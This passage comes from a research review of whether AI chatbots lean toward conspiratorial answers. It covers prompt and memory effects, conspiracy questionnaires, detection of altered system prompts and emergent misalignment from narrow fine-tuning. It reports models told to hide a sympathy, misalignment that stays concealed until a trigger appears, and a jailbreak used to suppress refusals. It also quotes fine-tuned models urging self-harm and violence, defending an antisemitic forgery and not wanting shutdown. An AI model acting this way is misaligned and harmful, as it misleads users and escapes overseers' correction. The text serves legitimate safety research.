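Only the change in Opus 5.5 was statistically significant on its own, and each percentage for a Claude model is based on 50 answers. Hagar reports that the main effects, except this one, survived checks such as dropping any single question. The average of 6.3 points doesn't describe any of the models very well, because one model changed a great deal and three never cited the articles.

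Part of the gap between the two companies arises because the Claude models cite more sources. They cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten articles on average, while the OpenAI models cited between 2.6 and 3.1. If the models had picked articles at random, the Claude models would have cited the false one in roughly two thirds of their answers and the OpenAI models in a little under a third. Without the memory, every model cited the false articles less often than that, so all of them were already avoiding these articles. The memory weakened that avoidance in Opus 5.5 but did not make it favour the conspiratorial source over the others.

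A model may also cite an article without endorsing it, either to rebut it or to show a user what claims are circulating. Hagar treats the citations as a way for users to come across such claims, and did not score whether the answers accepted them.

The memory mentions both distrust of the media and interest in a particular theory. Opus 5.5 may have cited more conspiratorial articles because it treated newspapers as less reliable, or because it selected material relevant to the user's project. To separate these explanations, Hagar would have needed a memory that mentioned only the distrust.

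Favouring right-leaning publishers does not seem to be enough to make a model cite fringe sources. The memory of media distrust moved the first three citations towards right-leaning publishers by 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. A memory that the user was a Republican moved them by almost exactly the same amount but produced no detectable increase in citations of the false articles. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the presence of a memory alone was not responsible either.

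All of this concerns a user's distrust, and a model that adapts its sources to a sceptical user is at least partly mirroring that user. A developer's instruction to distrust the media would apply to every user and carry more authority than a remembered fact about the user, so it might have a larger effect. It might also have a smaller one, because it would give the model no sign that the user wanted to read about a theory.

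### Political identities and conspiracy questionnaires

The most direct studies of whether models agree with conspiracy theories give them questionnaires that psychologists designed for people. The Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale has 15 statements, which respondents rate from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). The statements cover government crimes, aliens, secret control of world events, threats to health and freedom, and the suppression of information, without referring to particular historical theories. The score is the average rating, and 3 is neutral. The Conspiracy Mentality Scale has 11 statements and gives separate scores for conspiratorial thinking and for "rational scepticism", which includes agreeing that many things happen without the public's knowledge.

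An early study, *Behind the Screen* (Weber, Rutinowski and Pauly, 2024), gave both scales to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT in 2023, 100 times each. It then repeated the first scale after assigning the models far-left or far-right views.

| Assigned views | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.31 | 2.44 |
| Far left | 3.91 | 3.59 |
| Far right | 2.92 | 4.12 |

By default, both models scored close to the average of 2.22 in a sample of 208 people. Assigning them either political extreme raised their scores, consistent with research showing that conspiracy belief tends to be more common at both ends of the political spectrum. The prompts named only a political position and left the models to infer the attitude to conspiracies. This is a kind of spillover that persona inference predicts, although the prompts explicitly asked for the persona.

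In *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?*, Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They combined four questionnaires into 126 statements and gave them to four open models, including a version of Google's Gemma 3 without its safeguards. With no identity assigned, the models mildly agreed that the truth is hidden from the public (3.8 on average) and that there are no coincidences (3.4), but they disagreed with statements about aliens and UFOs (2.2).

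The researchers then described a respondent's age, sex, race, wealth and party, and asked the models to predict that person's answers. Almost any description moved the scores towards 3, the middle of the scale. Because the models had initially rejected many of the statements, this raised their average agreement. Republican profiles produced higher scores than Democratic ones, but the differences between groups were small compared with this overall shift.

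This is a useful check on Weber and colleagues' result because they did not test a moderate identity. GPT-3.5's rise from 2.31 to 2.92 in the far-right role could be due solely to having an identity, whatever its politics. The other three scores went well past the midpoint, so the extreme politics probably contributed to those.

The largest effect came from adding conspiracy beliefs to the description. Corso and colleagues sorted the conspiracy statements into five themes, put statements from one theme into the prompt as the respondent's beliefs, and tested the models on all five. Average agreement with the statements rose above 4.5. Answers to oddball questions unrelated to conspiracies barely changed, so the prompt had not just made the models agree with everything.

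Giving the models a few statements on one theme led them to agree with statements on others, as a conspiratorial persona should. But the prompt supplied the conspiracy beliefs, and the task was to predict the answers of someone who held them. People who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others, so a good prediction would show high agreement. Corso and colleagues call this ordinary instruction-following and not a safety failure in itself. They are concerned because the models played the part without the refusals they typically give when asked for more openly harmful content.

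The models also agreed slightly more with statements in favour of open-minded thinking, although open-minded people tend to believe fewer conspiracy theories. Corso and colleagues suggest that the models may associate a taste for alternative explanations with open-mindedness. If so, a system prompt that praised open-mindedness or independence might also lead to more conspiratorial answers. They did not test this, and the increase in agreement was small enough that it could have other causes.

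### What a questionnaire score means for a model

A high score from a person suggests a lasting disposition that will show up in other situations, whereas a high score from a model describes how it answered certain statements under a certain prompt. Weber and colleagues caution that a model has no experiences or beliefs for the questionnaire to uncover, and Corso and colleagues say they are measuring patterns of response, not a state of mind. A model's score would be informative if it predicted what the model tells users in ordinary conversations, but neither group tested this.

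The questionnaires also mix reasonable suspicion with fringe belief. One statement in Corso and colleagues' collection is that politicians usually do not reveal the true motives for their decisions, and agreeing with it is hardly a sign of contrarianism. The models gave it an average of 3.9, slightly below the 4.05 that people gave it in an earlier survey. The models agreed much more than people did that events which seem unconnected are often the result of secret activities, with an average of 3.8 compared with 2.88.

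GPT-4 scored 4.18 for the suppression of information and 1.41 for the concealment of aliens on the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale. On the Conspiracy Mentality Scale, it scored 93% for rational scepticism and 62% for conspiratorial thinking. A model that became more willing to say that institutions sometimes hide things would score higher on either study's general measure, even if it rejected every specific fringe claim.

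The test format can also distort the scores. Weber and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that suppresses refusals, to get the models to answer the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale. The scores therefore show what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered when they had to pick a number, whereas ChatGPT might have told a user that it had no opinion. A rating of 3 could also mean either that the model rates the evidence as balanced or that it is avoiding the question.

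### Detecting changes to Grok 4's prompt

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) used Grok 4's actual system prompt, but studied whether outsiders could detect a change in it. Its method collects two batches of answers to the same questions and turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages each batch and measures how similar the averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the batches many times to see how often chance alone would produce averages at least as far apart. If this happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, it reports that the prompts differ.

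It got all 50 Grok 4 comparisons right, 37 with a changed prompt and 13 without. Kröger and Barkett changed the prompt to give it a conservative Christian slant. They added a line that prioritized answers in keeping with traditional values, individual liberty and "Judeo-Christian ethics". They also replaced xAI's instruction to take a non-partisan view of loaded political questions with one to take a view that respected family values, limited government and faith, and edited the lines on Grok's identity and choice of sources.

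xAI's own lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were already in the version that Kröger and Barkett used as their neutral baseline. The experiment therefore cannot show what those lines do. It compares one slanted prompt with another that some readers would also consider slanted.

Kröger and Barkett also tested prompts that described GPT-4o, a smaller version of it and Claude Sonnet 4 as sympathetic to a particular controversy and told them not to mention this sympathy. The controversies ranged from the claim that the moon landing was faked to real scandals such as Bridgegate, the politically motivated lane closures in New Jersey. The questions were about general topics such as inequality and education. The method still detected 185 of the 186 altered prompts, with two false alarms in 114 comparisons where nothing had changed.

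Sympathy for one conspiracy theory may not have spread to a model's politics in general, because the prompts also asked for subtle, delicate or refined phrasing, which could shift the averages without changing any opinion. Kröger and Barkett note that even a typing error in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift. The method detects changes in the answers, but someone has to read them to find out whether they endorse anything false.

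## Fine-tuning experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on a small set of examples about one subject can change how it answers questions on many others. When the change is towards harmful or hostile behaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. A developer who trains a model to be provocative about one subject might therefore make it provocative, or even harmful or hostile, on many others.

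### Insecure code and the implied motive

Betley and colleagues first demonstrated emergent misalignment in 2025, and Nature published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

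The test questions were open-ended, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so that gibberish did not count. The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

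In the most informative control, the user asked for almost the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Supplying security holes for a lesson is helpful, whereas slipping them into a customer's program is careless or malicious, so the assistant's implied motive seems to have mattered more than the code. By the same logic, training a model to explain what moon-landing deniers believe should be much safer than training it to volunteer their claims as fact.

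This control does not always give such a clear result. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5, a smaller open model with 14 billion weights. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers with the insecure code than with the educational version, but this difference did not appear in the model's later answers.

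### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) examines what this kind of training changes inside a model. It first shows that the effect also occurs outside code. Training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

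The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into "features", many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's activity on 44 test questions before and after training on wrong answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then "steered" the original GPT-4o by adding each of these features to its internal activity, and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

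The strongest of the ten features responded mainly to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned without fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Some reasoning models that the researchers had trained by rewarding wrong answers referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

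Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona made it recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Steering it with a feature for sarcasm and satire did make it less accurate. Wang and colleagues did not test fringe claims, but if the same pattern holds for them, the toxic persona is not the main thing to look for in a model that has started to deny the moon landings.

Reversing the damage took little training. Wang and colleagues further trained the model they had trained on insecure code, this time using secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1% after about 120 examples. Using the same amount of correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal even after much longer training.

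Later work gives reasons for caution about this result. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model, but found that differences in the length of the training answers largely explained the effect. With the lengths evened out, training could repeatedly misalign and realign models. The paper did not retest OpenAI's model, so that model's recovery may still be genuine. Domingues and colleagues also point to experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies only hid the misalignment. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained the right trigger.

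### Training on unpopular tastes

The experiment closest to contrarianism is in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (Woodruff, 2025). Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models tended to like art, music and atmospheres that most people dislike, and so trained a model on these unpopular tastes alone, with no bad advice, to see whether it would become misaligned.

In each training example, a user asked an open question about taste and the assistant expressed an unpopular preference. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which Woodruff co-wrote, describes how to build such a dataset. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 for unpopular preferences in visual art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere, then generated casual conversations, reviews, diary entries and social media posts that expressed them with varying intensity. The instructions for Woodruff's dataset did not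 mention harm.

After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from Betley and colleagues' study an average of 15.9% of the time. Woodruff then trained the model on popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and found notably less misalignment. Woodruff also tried longer answers in which the assistant explained its taste, either mildly or strongly. The unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the assistant expressed them mildly. The pattern also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

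*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports a retest of training on aesthetic preferences that found a smaller effect. After the training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, which is still similar to the 4.0% another group had reported after training on insecure code.

A reader objected to Woodruff's note, asking how anyone could tell that the model had learned to say evil things and not just unpopular ones. A model that had learned to say what most people would reject might endorse both accordion polka remixes and the belief that the Earth is flat. If the reader is right, the experiment is better evidence of contrarianism than of malice.

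Separating the two possibilities requires cases where the unpopular answer is the better one. The same reader suggested using career advice. Claude Sonnet 4 rates "follow your passion" as popular but poor advice. A model that has learned to be unpopular should keep criticising it, while one that has learned to do harm should start recommending it. Factual misconceptions would give a cleaner test. A contrarian model should correctly deny that people use only 10% of their brains, because many people believe it, and should also deny that the Earth is round. A malicious model would have no reason to correct the 10% myth. Woodruff's note does not include a test of this kind.

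Another reader suggested varying the assistant's manner. Someone who names a despised band with a smirk is probably trying to provoke, while someone who is embarrassed to admit liking it probably just likes it. If only the defiant version causes misalignment, the model has inferred from the data that the assistant is a provocateur. Woodruff's mild versions are a step towards this test, but they don't make the assistant sound embarrassed. A third reader pointed out that the standard questions include requests for advice, where a misaligned answer may be physically dangerous, so "unpopular" does not describe such answers very well.

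A preference does not have to be unpopular to spread in this way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about music written in the voice of a conservative, working-class American who prefers country, a common taste. The model then expressed extreme views in 51% of its answers to eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", compared with 6% after training on a progressive listener's answers and 0% without fine-tuning. The country fan's answers did contain some moral judgement, such as a remark about filthy lyrics, so the training data conveyed more than a choice of genre.

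The direction of such a shift can be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political beliefs changed substantially, but the two usually gave similar answers, and neither became clearly liberal or conservative.

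### From food pseudoscience to a forged conspiracy

Nobody seems to have trained a model on one conspiracy theory and measured how far it accepts others. Graham and colleagues came closest with experiments on food safety. They wrote three sets of answers to the same 100 questions. The first was scientifically accurate, the second kept the accurate content but used the tone of a wellness magazine, and the third was pseudoscientific and encouraged distrust of experts. One pseudoscientific answer described the temperature range in which bacteria multiply as "more flexible than we're told".

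The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set and tested the resulting models on other subjects. In the table, credulity runs from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous). Pushback measures how firmly the model resisted users with dangerous delusions, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). The last column comes from the eight open questions about social groups and issues. The last row shows a model they trained on 200 right-leaning answers about economics. They did not measure its credulity.

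| Training answers | Credulity about history | Pushback against delusions | Extreme answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0% |
| Accurate | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Accurate, in a wellness tone | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0% |
| Pseudoscientific | 0.97 | 0.10 | 69% |
| Right-leaning economics | – | 0.82 | 28% |

The model trained on food pseudoscience endorsed fringe claims far from its training data. It suggested that the death toll at Tiananmen Square might have been only a few dozen. One user said that the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, an antisemitic forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world, was fake. The model disagreed, arguing that the emphatic debunking was itself suspicious. This is the reasoning described earlier, which treats a denial as a sign of a cover-up. The model also agreed with nearly every delusion that users brought to it, but mirroring can't explain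 this answer, because it contradicted the user.

Some of this model's errors may reflect general damage, since it lost 16.2 percentage points on a standard test of school mathematics. It also scored 0.93 for credulity on questions about hobbies and games, which the researchers had included as a control. The score must therefore partly measure a wellness-magazine style, which can appear in an answer about jigsaw puzzles without any false belief.

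The version trained on accurate content in a wellness tone is more informative in some ways, because it kept its mathematical ability and its training data contained no false claims. It still became noticeably softer with deluded users. When one blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, it offered sympathy, whereas the original GPT-4.1 had corrected the misconception. The test suggested earlier for persona inference was to change the voice while keeping the content, and here changing the voice alone had an effect.

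Political provocation did not spread in the same way. The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers to 70% of the questions about Jewish people and discussed race science when users framed it academically. But Graham and colleagues observed that it resisted conspiracy theories, and it pushed back against delusions slightly more than the original model. Training on a professorial voice seems to have made the model act like a professor with offensive opinions rather than a conspiracy theorist. This separation between offensive opinions and conspiracy theories is not reliable, because a model trained on more practical right-leaning business answers pushed back less (0.51) and said that the Protocols "hit a nerve".

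Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can also change its positions on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in four small models fine-tuned on single topics such as race or immigration. They traced part of the effect to "general political neurons", which influenced a model's position on every topic tested. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the effect by about 20%.

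### Training a model against its own beliefs

Most of this training data hinted at a character, such as a careless programmer or a wellness guru. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain falsehoods with no harmful content are enough to change behaviour broadly. They generated wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports, and asked a model to rewrite them three times, making them more wrong each time. They then sorted all the answers into five levels of wrongness. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, one of the least wrong answers was Madrid, and one of the most wrong was that the tower was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

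The researchers trained Qwen3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, separately on each level of wrongness. In arithmetic, its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less plausible the training answers were to the original model, the more misaligned the fine-tuned model became. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers when writing freely but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions.

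A second experiment changed one fact at a time. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model strongly believed and created two sets of false answers about each. For the "instructed" set, they told a model to assert the false version and never admit that it was false. For the "immersive" set, they described a world in which the false version was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. The immersive set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

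To measure belief, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model treats a statement as true. With the instructed sets, all the models asserted the falsehood, but the most misaligned ones had not come to believe it. Misalignment rose with how strongly a model still favoured the truth after training (a correlation of 0.96, leaving out one exceptional fact).

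The correlation does not prove that disbelief caused the misalignment. The two sets differed in wording as well as in how convincing they were, and very wrong answers are also more absurd, which the model might associate with someone joking. But Wang and colleagues had found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Their scoring may explain part of this conflict, because they classed satirical and absurd answers as incoherent, and the models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more of those.

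Anthropic's persona vectors might help developers spot such data before training on it. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that separates answers showing a trait, such as dishonesty, from answers without it. Developers can measure how far training has moved a model in that direction, or check a dataset for the trait beforehand by running it through the model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose most as the training answers became more wrong. But the instructed and immersive sets had similar persona vector scores, so the scores could not be used to tell which set would do more damage. A content filter flagged at most 2.2% of either set.

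None of these experiments trained a model on conspiracy theories, so applying their results to fringe claims is an inference. Models have absorbed a great deal of evidence that astronauts landed on the moon, so training one to say that NASA faked the landings would probably leave much of its belief in them intact. In these experiments, training caused the most misalignment when the model still disbelieved what it was trained to say. The result might resemble a model that has learned to assert what it believes is false, on this subject and others, more than a sincere conspiracy theorist. Adding a consistent false history to the training might reduce the misalignment, but only by making the model believe the claim.

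The same argument could apply to true claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a correction looks false to a model if it contradicts the model's beliefs, even when the correction is right. Training Grok on "divisive facts", as Musk proposed, could therefore carry some of this risk even if every fact were accurate. Training a model to keep its right answers under pressure, as Ma and colleagues did, should carry less risk, because it teaches the model to assert what it already believes.

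### Why the broad change is easier to learn

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and change nothing else. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, presented at ICLR 2026, Soligo and colleagues argue that training finds a broad solution more easily than this narrow one. Intuitively, the narrow solution requires both a new behaviour and a rule that confines it to one subject, while the broad one requires only the behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for narrower solutions by varying the training schedule. They found no strong case in which a model fitted the training data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere, though this doesn't show that none exists.

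Wang and colleagues' explanation amounts to persona inference during training. Fine-tuning can fit the new examples by strengthening a persona the model already has, which also brings out that persona's other behaviours. The formula given earlier shows how fast this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provocateur persona starts with a weight of 1% and expresses unpopular tastes 60% of the time, while the ordinary Assistant does so 5% of the time. Each unpopular answer in the training data then multiplies the provocateur's odds by 12, so its weight rises to 11% after one example, 59% after two and 95% after three. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes' rule, but the arithmetic shows why hundreds of consistent examples can have a much larger effect than one suggestive phrase.

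A persona with odd tastes and otherwise ordinary views would explain Woodruff's data as well as a provocateur would. How much fine-tuning on this data strengthens each persona depends on how common each was in the model's pretraining text.

Nadaf provides direct evidence that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5 identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. The differences in the model's internal activity between the two prompts overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model with no fine-tuning raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. Blocking them is not yet a practical remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in the training data.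 Nadaf tested only one model.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning does not just replace a good character with a bad one, but also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They asked four models to play 100 different people and answer a questionnaire about moral values, before and after training on insecure or secure code. GPT-4o originally chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. This rose to 73% after training on insecure code, but also to 48% after training on secure code.

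The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. Their consistency score fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning itself caused much of the drop. Accuracy on a general knowledge test did not fall detectably. When answering as themselves, most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness highly, whereas the original models gave these low ratings when asked to play a toxic character. This is hard to explain if the training only switched the models to such a character.

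Costa and Vicente accept that both changes can occur together, but the two accounts predict different responses to fringe claims. A model with a new conspiratorial persona should endorse related theories fairly consistently, whereas a model whose personas have collapsed should swing between firmly endorsing and firmly rejecting the same claim when asked repeatedly. Current tests would probably not detect this difference. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues scores eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately, because models with the same overall rate can behave very differently, but it does not include endorsement of conspiracy theories.

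### Whether a system prompt can do the same

Graham and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. They put five of the training examples into a system prompt for the original GPT-4.1 and told the model to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. In the prompt, the right-leaning examples produced about four fifths of the fine-tuned model's shift on economics but almost none of its shift on other topics. The left-leaning examples produced most of the shift on other topics as well. Examples in the wellness tone moved answers about alternative medicine a third as much as fine-tuning did.

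On this evidence, a prompt often changes behaviour in the same direction as fine-tuning but less strongly, especially where it conflicts with safety training. Examples of insecure code in a prompt, for instance, did not make GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. But Costa and Vicente cite experiments by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow examples in a prompt did cause broad misalignment. Directly telling a model to play a character can also have a stronger effect than training. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 expressed a set of attitudes, such as not wanting to be shut down, 31.5% of the time on average after other researchers had trained it to claim consciousness, and 82.3% of the time when a prompt told it to pretend to be conscious.

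The fine-tuning results make persona inference a more plausible mechanism, since models evidently link tastes, tone and politics to broader characters. But an instruction to distrust the media is neither a set of examples nor a request for a character. The results do not show that one such sentence is enough to trigger the inference, and the rates measured after fine-tuning cannot serve as estimates for prompts.

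These experiments do suggest that the same sentence could affect two models very differently. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment stayed hidden until a prompt resembled the training data. A line about political incorrectness might similarly bring out misalignment in a model fine-tuned on provocative material, even if it was harmless in a model without that training. This would reconcile the two main suspicions about Grok in July 2025, that the prompt was to blame and that the training was. To test the idea, xAI would have to give the July instructions and the same neutral questions to versions of Grok from before and after any such fine-tuning.

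## What chatbots say about conspiracy theories, and how it affects people

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly trained or instructed the models themselves. In audits, they instead question chatbots already on the market, with the training, search tools and instructions their developers gave them. In most audits, the leading chatbots reject false claims more often than they repeat them. Grok did poorly in two audits, but in another study its verdicts agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. Other experiments measured the effect on people and found that a chatbot instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory can be about as persuasive as one instructed to argue against it.

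### Curious questions about nine theories

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues tested how chatbots answer a "casually curious" user who has heard a rumour (*Just Asking Questions*, 2025). Some of the questions they wrote were neutral, such as why people think the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump was staged. Others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?" The researchers added no instructions, so the answers show each chatbot's default behaviour.

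Five of the nine theories were old ones about chemtrails, the Kennedy assassination, the September 11 attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and the "Great Replacement" of white populations. The other four were in the news at the time: that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating pets, that Trump had staged the attempt on his life, and that he or his advisers had rigged the 2024 election.

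The researchers checked each answer for ten features. Countering the theory with facts and pointing to verified sources counted in a chatbot's favour. Four features counted against it: "bothsidesing" (presenting the theory as equal to the established account), staying non-committal, playing down the theory's seriousness, and encouraging the user to investigate it further. The researchers also noted whether the answer described the theory, avoided the question, showed empathy or showed disapproval. Two coders agreed well on every feature except disapproval.

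All seven chatbots tended to call the theory a conspiracy theory and counter it with facts. Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, did this most consistently, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 of the questions. Grok-2 Mini stood out for bothsidesing, both with and without "Fun Mode", an option that promised "edgy" answers. The other three chatbots were Microsoft's Copilot and two versions of ChatGPT.

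Fun Mode presented conspiracy theories as having two legitimate sides more often than ordinary Grok did. It often made light of the theories and sent users to conspiratorial material. When the researchers asked whether Trump had rigged the election, Fun Mode joked that the truth was as elusive as dark matter. The answer is non-committal, but it would leave a curious user with less reason to reject the claim.

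Comparing the two versions is more informative than comparing companies, because both are labeled Grok-2 Mini. Users could turn on Fun Mode by typing a request, which suggests that it worked through instructions rather than separate training. If so, asking for an edgy manner weakened Grok's rejection of conspiracy theories even though nobody had asked it to doubt anything, as persona inference roughly predicts. But the evidence is thin, because the paper gives no percentages for individual chatbots and prints the same answer about September 11 as an example of both versions. The effect also had limits, since Fun Mode did no bothsidesing when a question blamed Israel for the attacks.

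Mirroring the user doesn't explain much of these results. Across all the chatbots, 78% of answers to leading questions countered the theory, compared with 73% of answers to neutral ones. The test used single questions, though, and a persistent user might have drawn more agreement from the chatbots.

The Kennedy assassination was the exception to nearly every pattern. All the chatbots were largely non-committal about it, which FitzGerald and colleagues attribute to questions still open after sixty years. But their coding scheme marks a chatbot down for suggesting that further investigation might uncover more, so it would penalize a model that was appropriately uncertain.

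xAI removed the Fun Mode switch in December 2024, and all the tested models are now obsolete. A similar option has since appeared. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, warned that teenagers could easily use Grok's "Conspiracy Mode". Since its users ask for a conspiratorial character, its answers would not be evidence of spillover.

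### Audits of newer chatbots

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating the claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a share of just over 28% for a January 2026 test of 11 chatbots on 10 claims.

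The rise in 2025 could have happened even if the models had not become more credulous. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had made the chatbots decline fewer questions and had given them access to the web. A chatbot that answers questions it used to refuse can get them wrong, and one that searches the web can repeat a newly published falsehood. NewsGuard's January audit also tested chatbots only on false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score.

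Two tests from August 2026 had mixed results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots about false narratives spread by foreign states. The chatbots mostly disputed these narratives. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, but still in most cases. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and other false claims, in some cases after it had published articles on them.

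Many of these errors probably have nothing to do with contrarianism. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A model that gets ordinary election questions wrong this often will also repeat some false claims even if it doesn't lean towards fringe views.

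The clearest result against Grok comes from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism. It held more than 25,000 conversations with six models between August and October 2025, starting within weeks of Grok's posts praising Hitler. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes tests using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Meta's Llama 31 and Grok 21, according to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*.

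These scores reflect how readily models comply with requests as well as how readily they accept conspiracy theories. ADL marked models down when they carried out a hateful request. On average, the models did worst when summarising documents, a task in which some supplied arguments for a hateful theory without objecting to it. A model can do this because the user asked for it, which is closer to sycophancy than to independent doubt.

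The audits also score refusals differently. ADL gave higher scores to models that refused a request and explained why, while NewsGuard counted refusals as failures in an audit of false claims that favour China. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk these claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A chatbot that declines to answer fails to inform the user, but it does not endorse the false claim.

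### Grok as a fact-checker

On X, people often tag Grok under a post to ask whether it is true. "Fact-checking using AI", a preprint by Renault, Mosleh, Lin, Pennycook and Rand, examined more than 1.5 million such requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, a period that includes the Grok scandals of May and July. The team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok-3's verdicts agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

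This is evidence against the idea that Grok routinely rejects mainstream judgements. It doesn't show that Grok is as reliable as a fact-checker, because a sample of 188 posts leaves a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, and two raters can agree equally often with a third while making different kinds of mistake. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a larger gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

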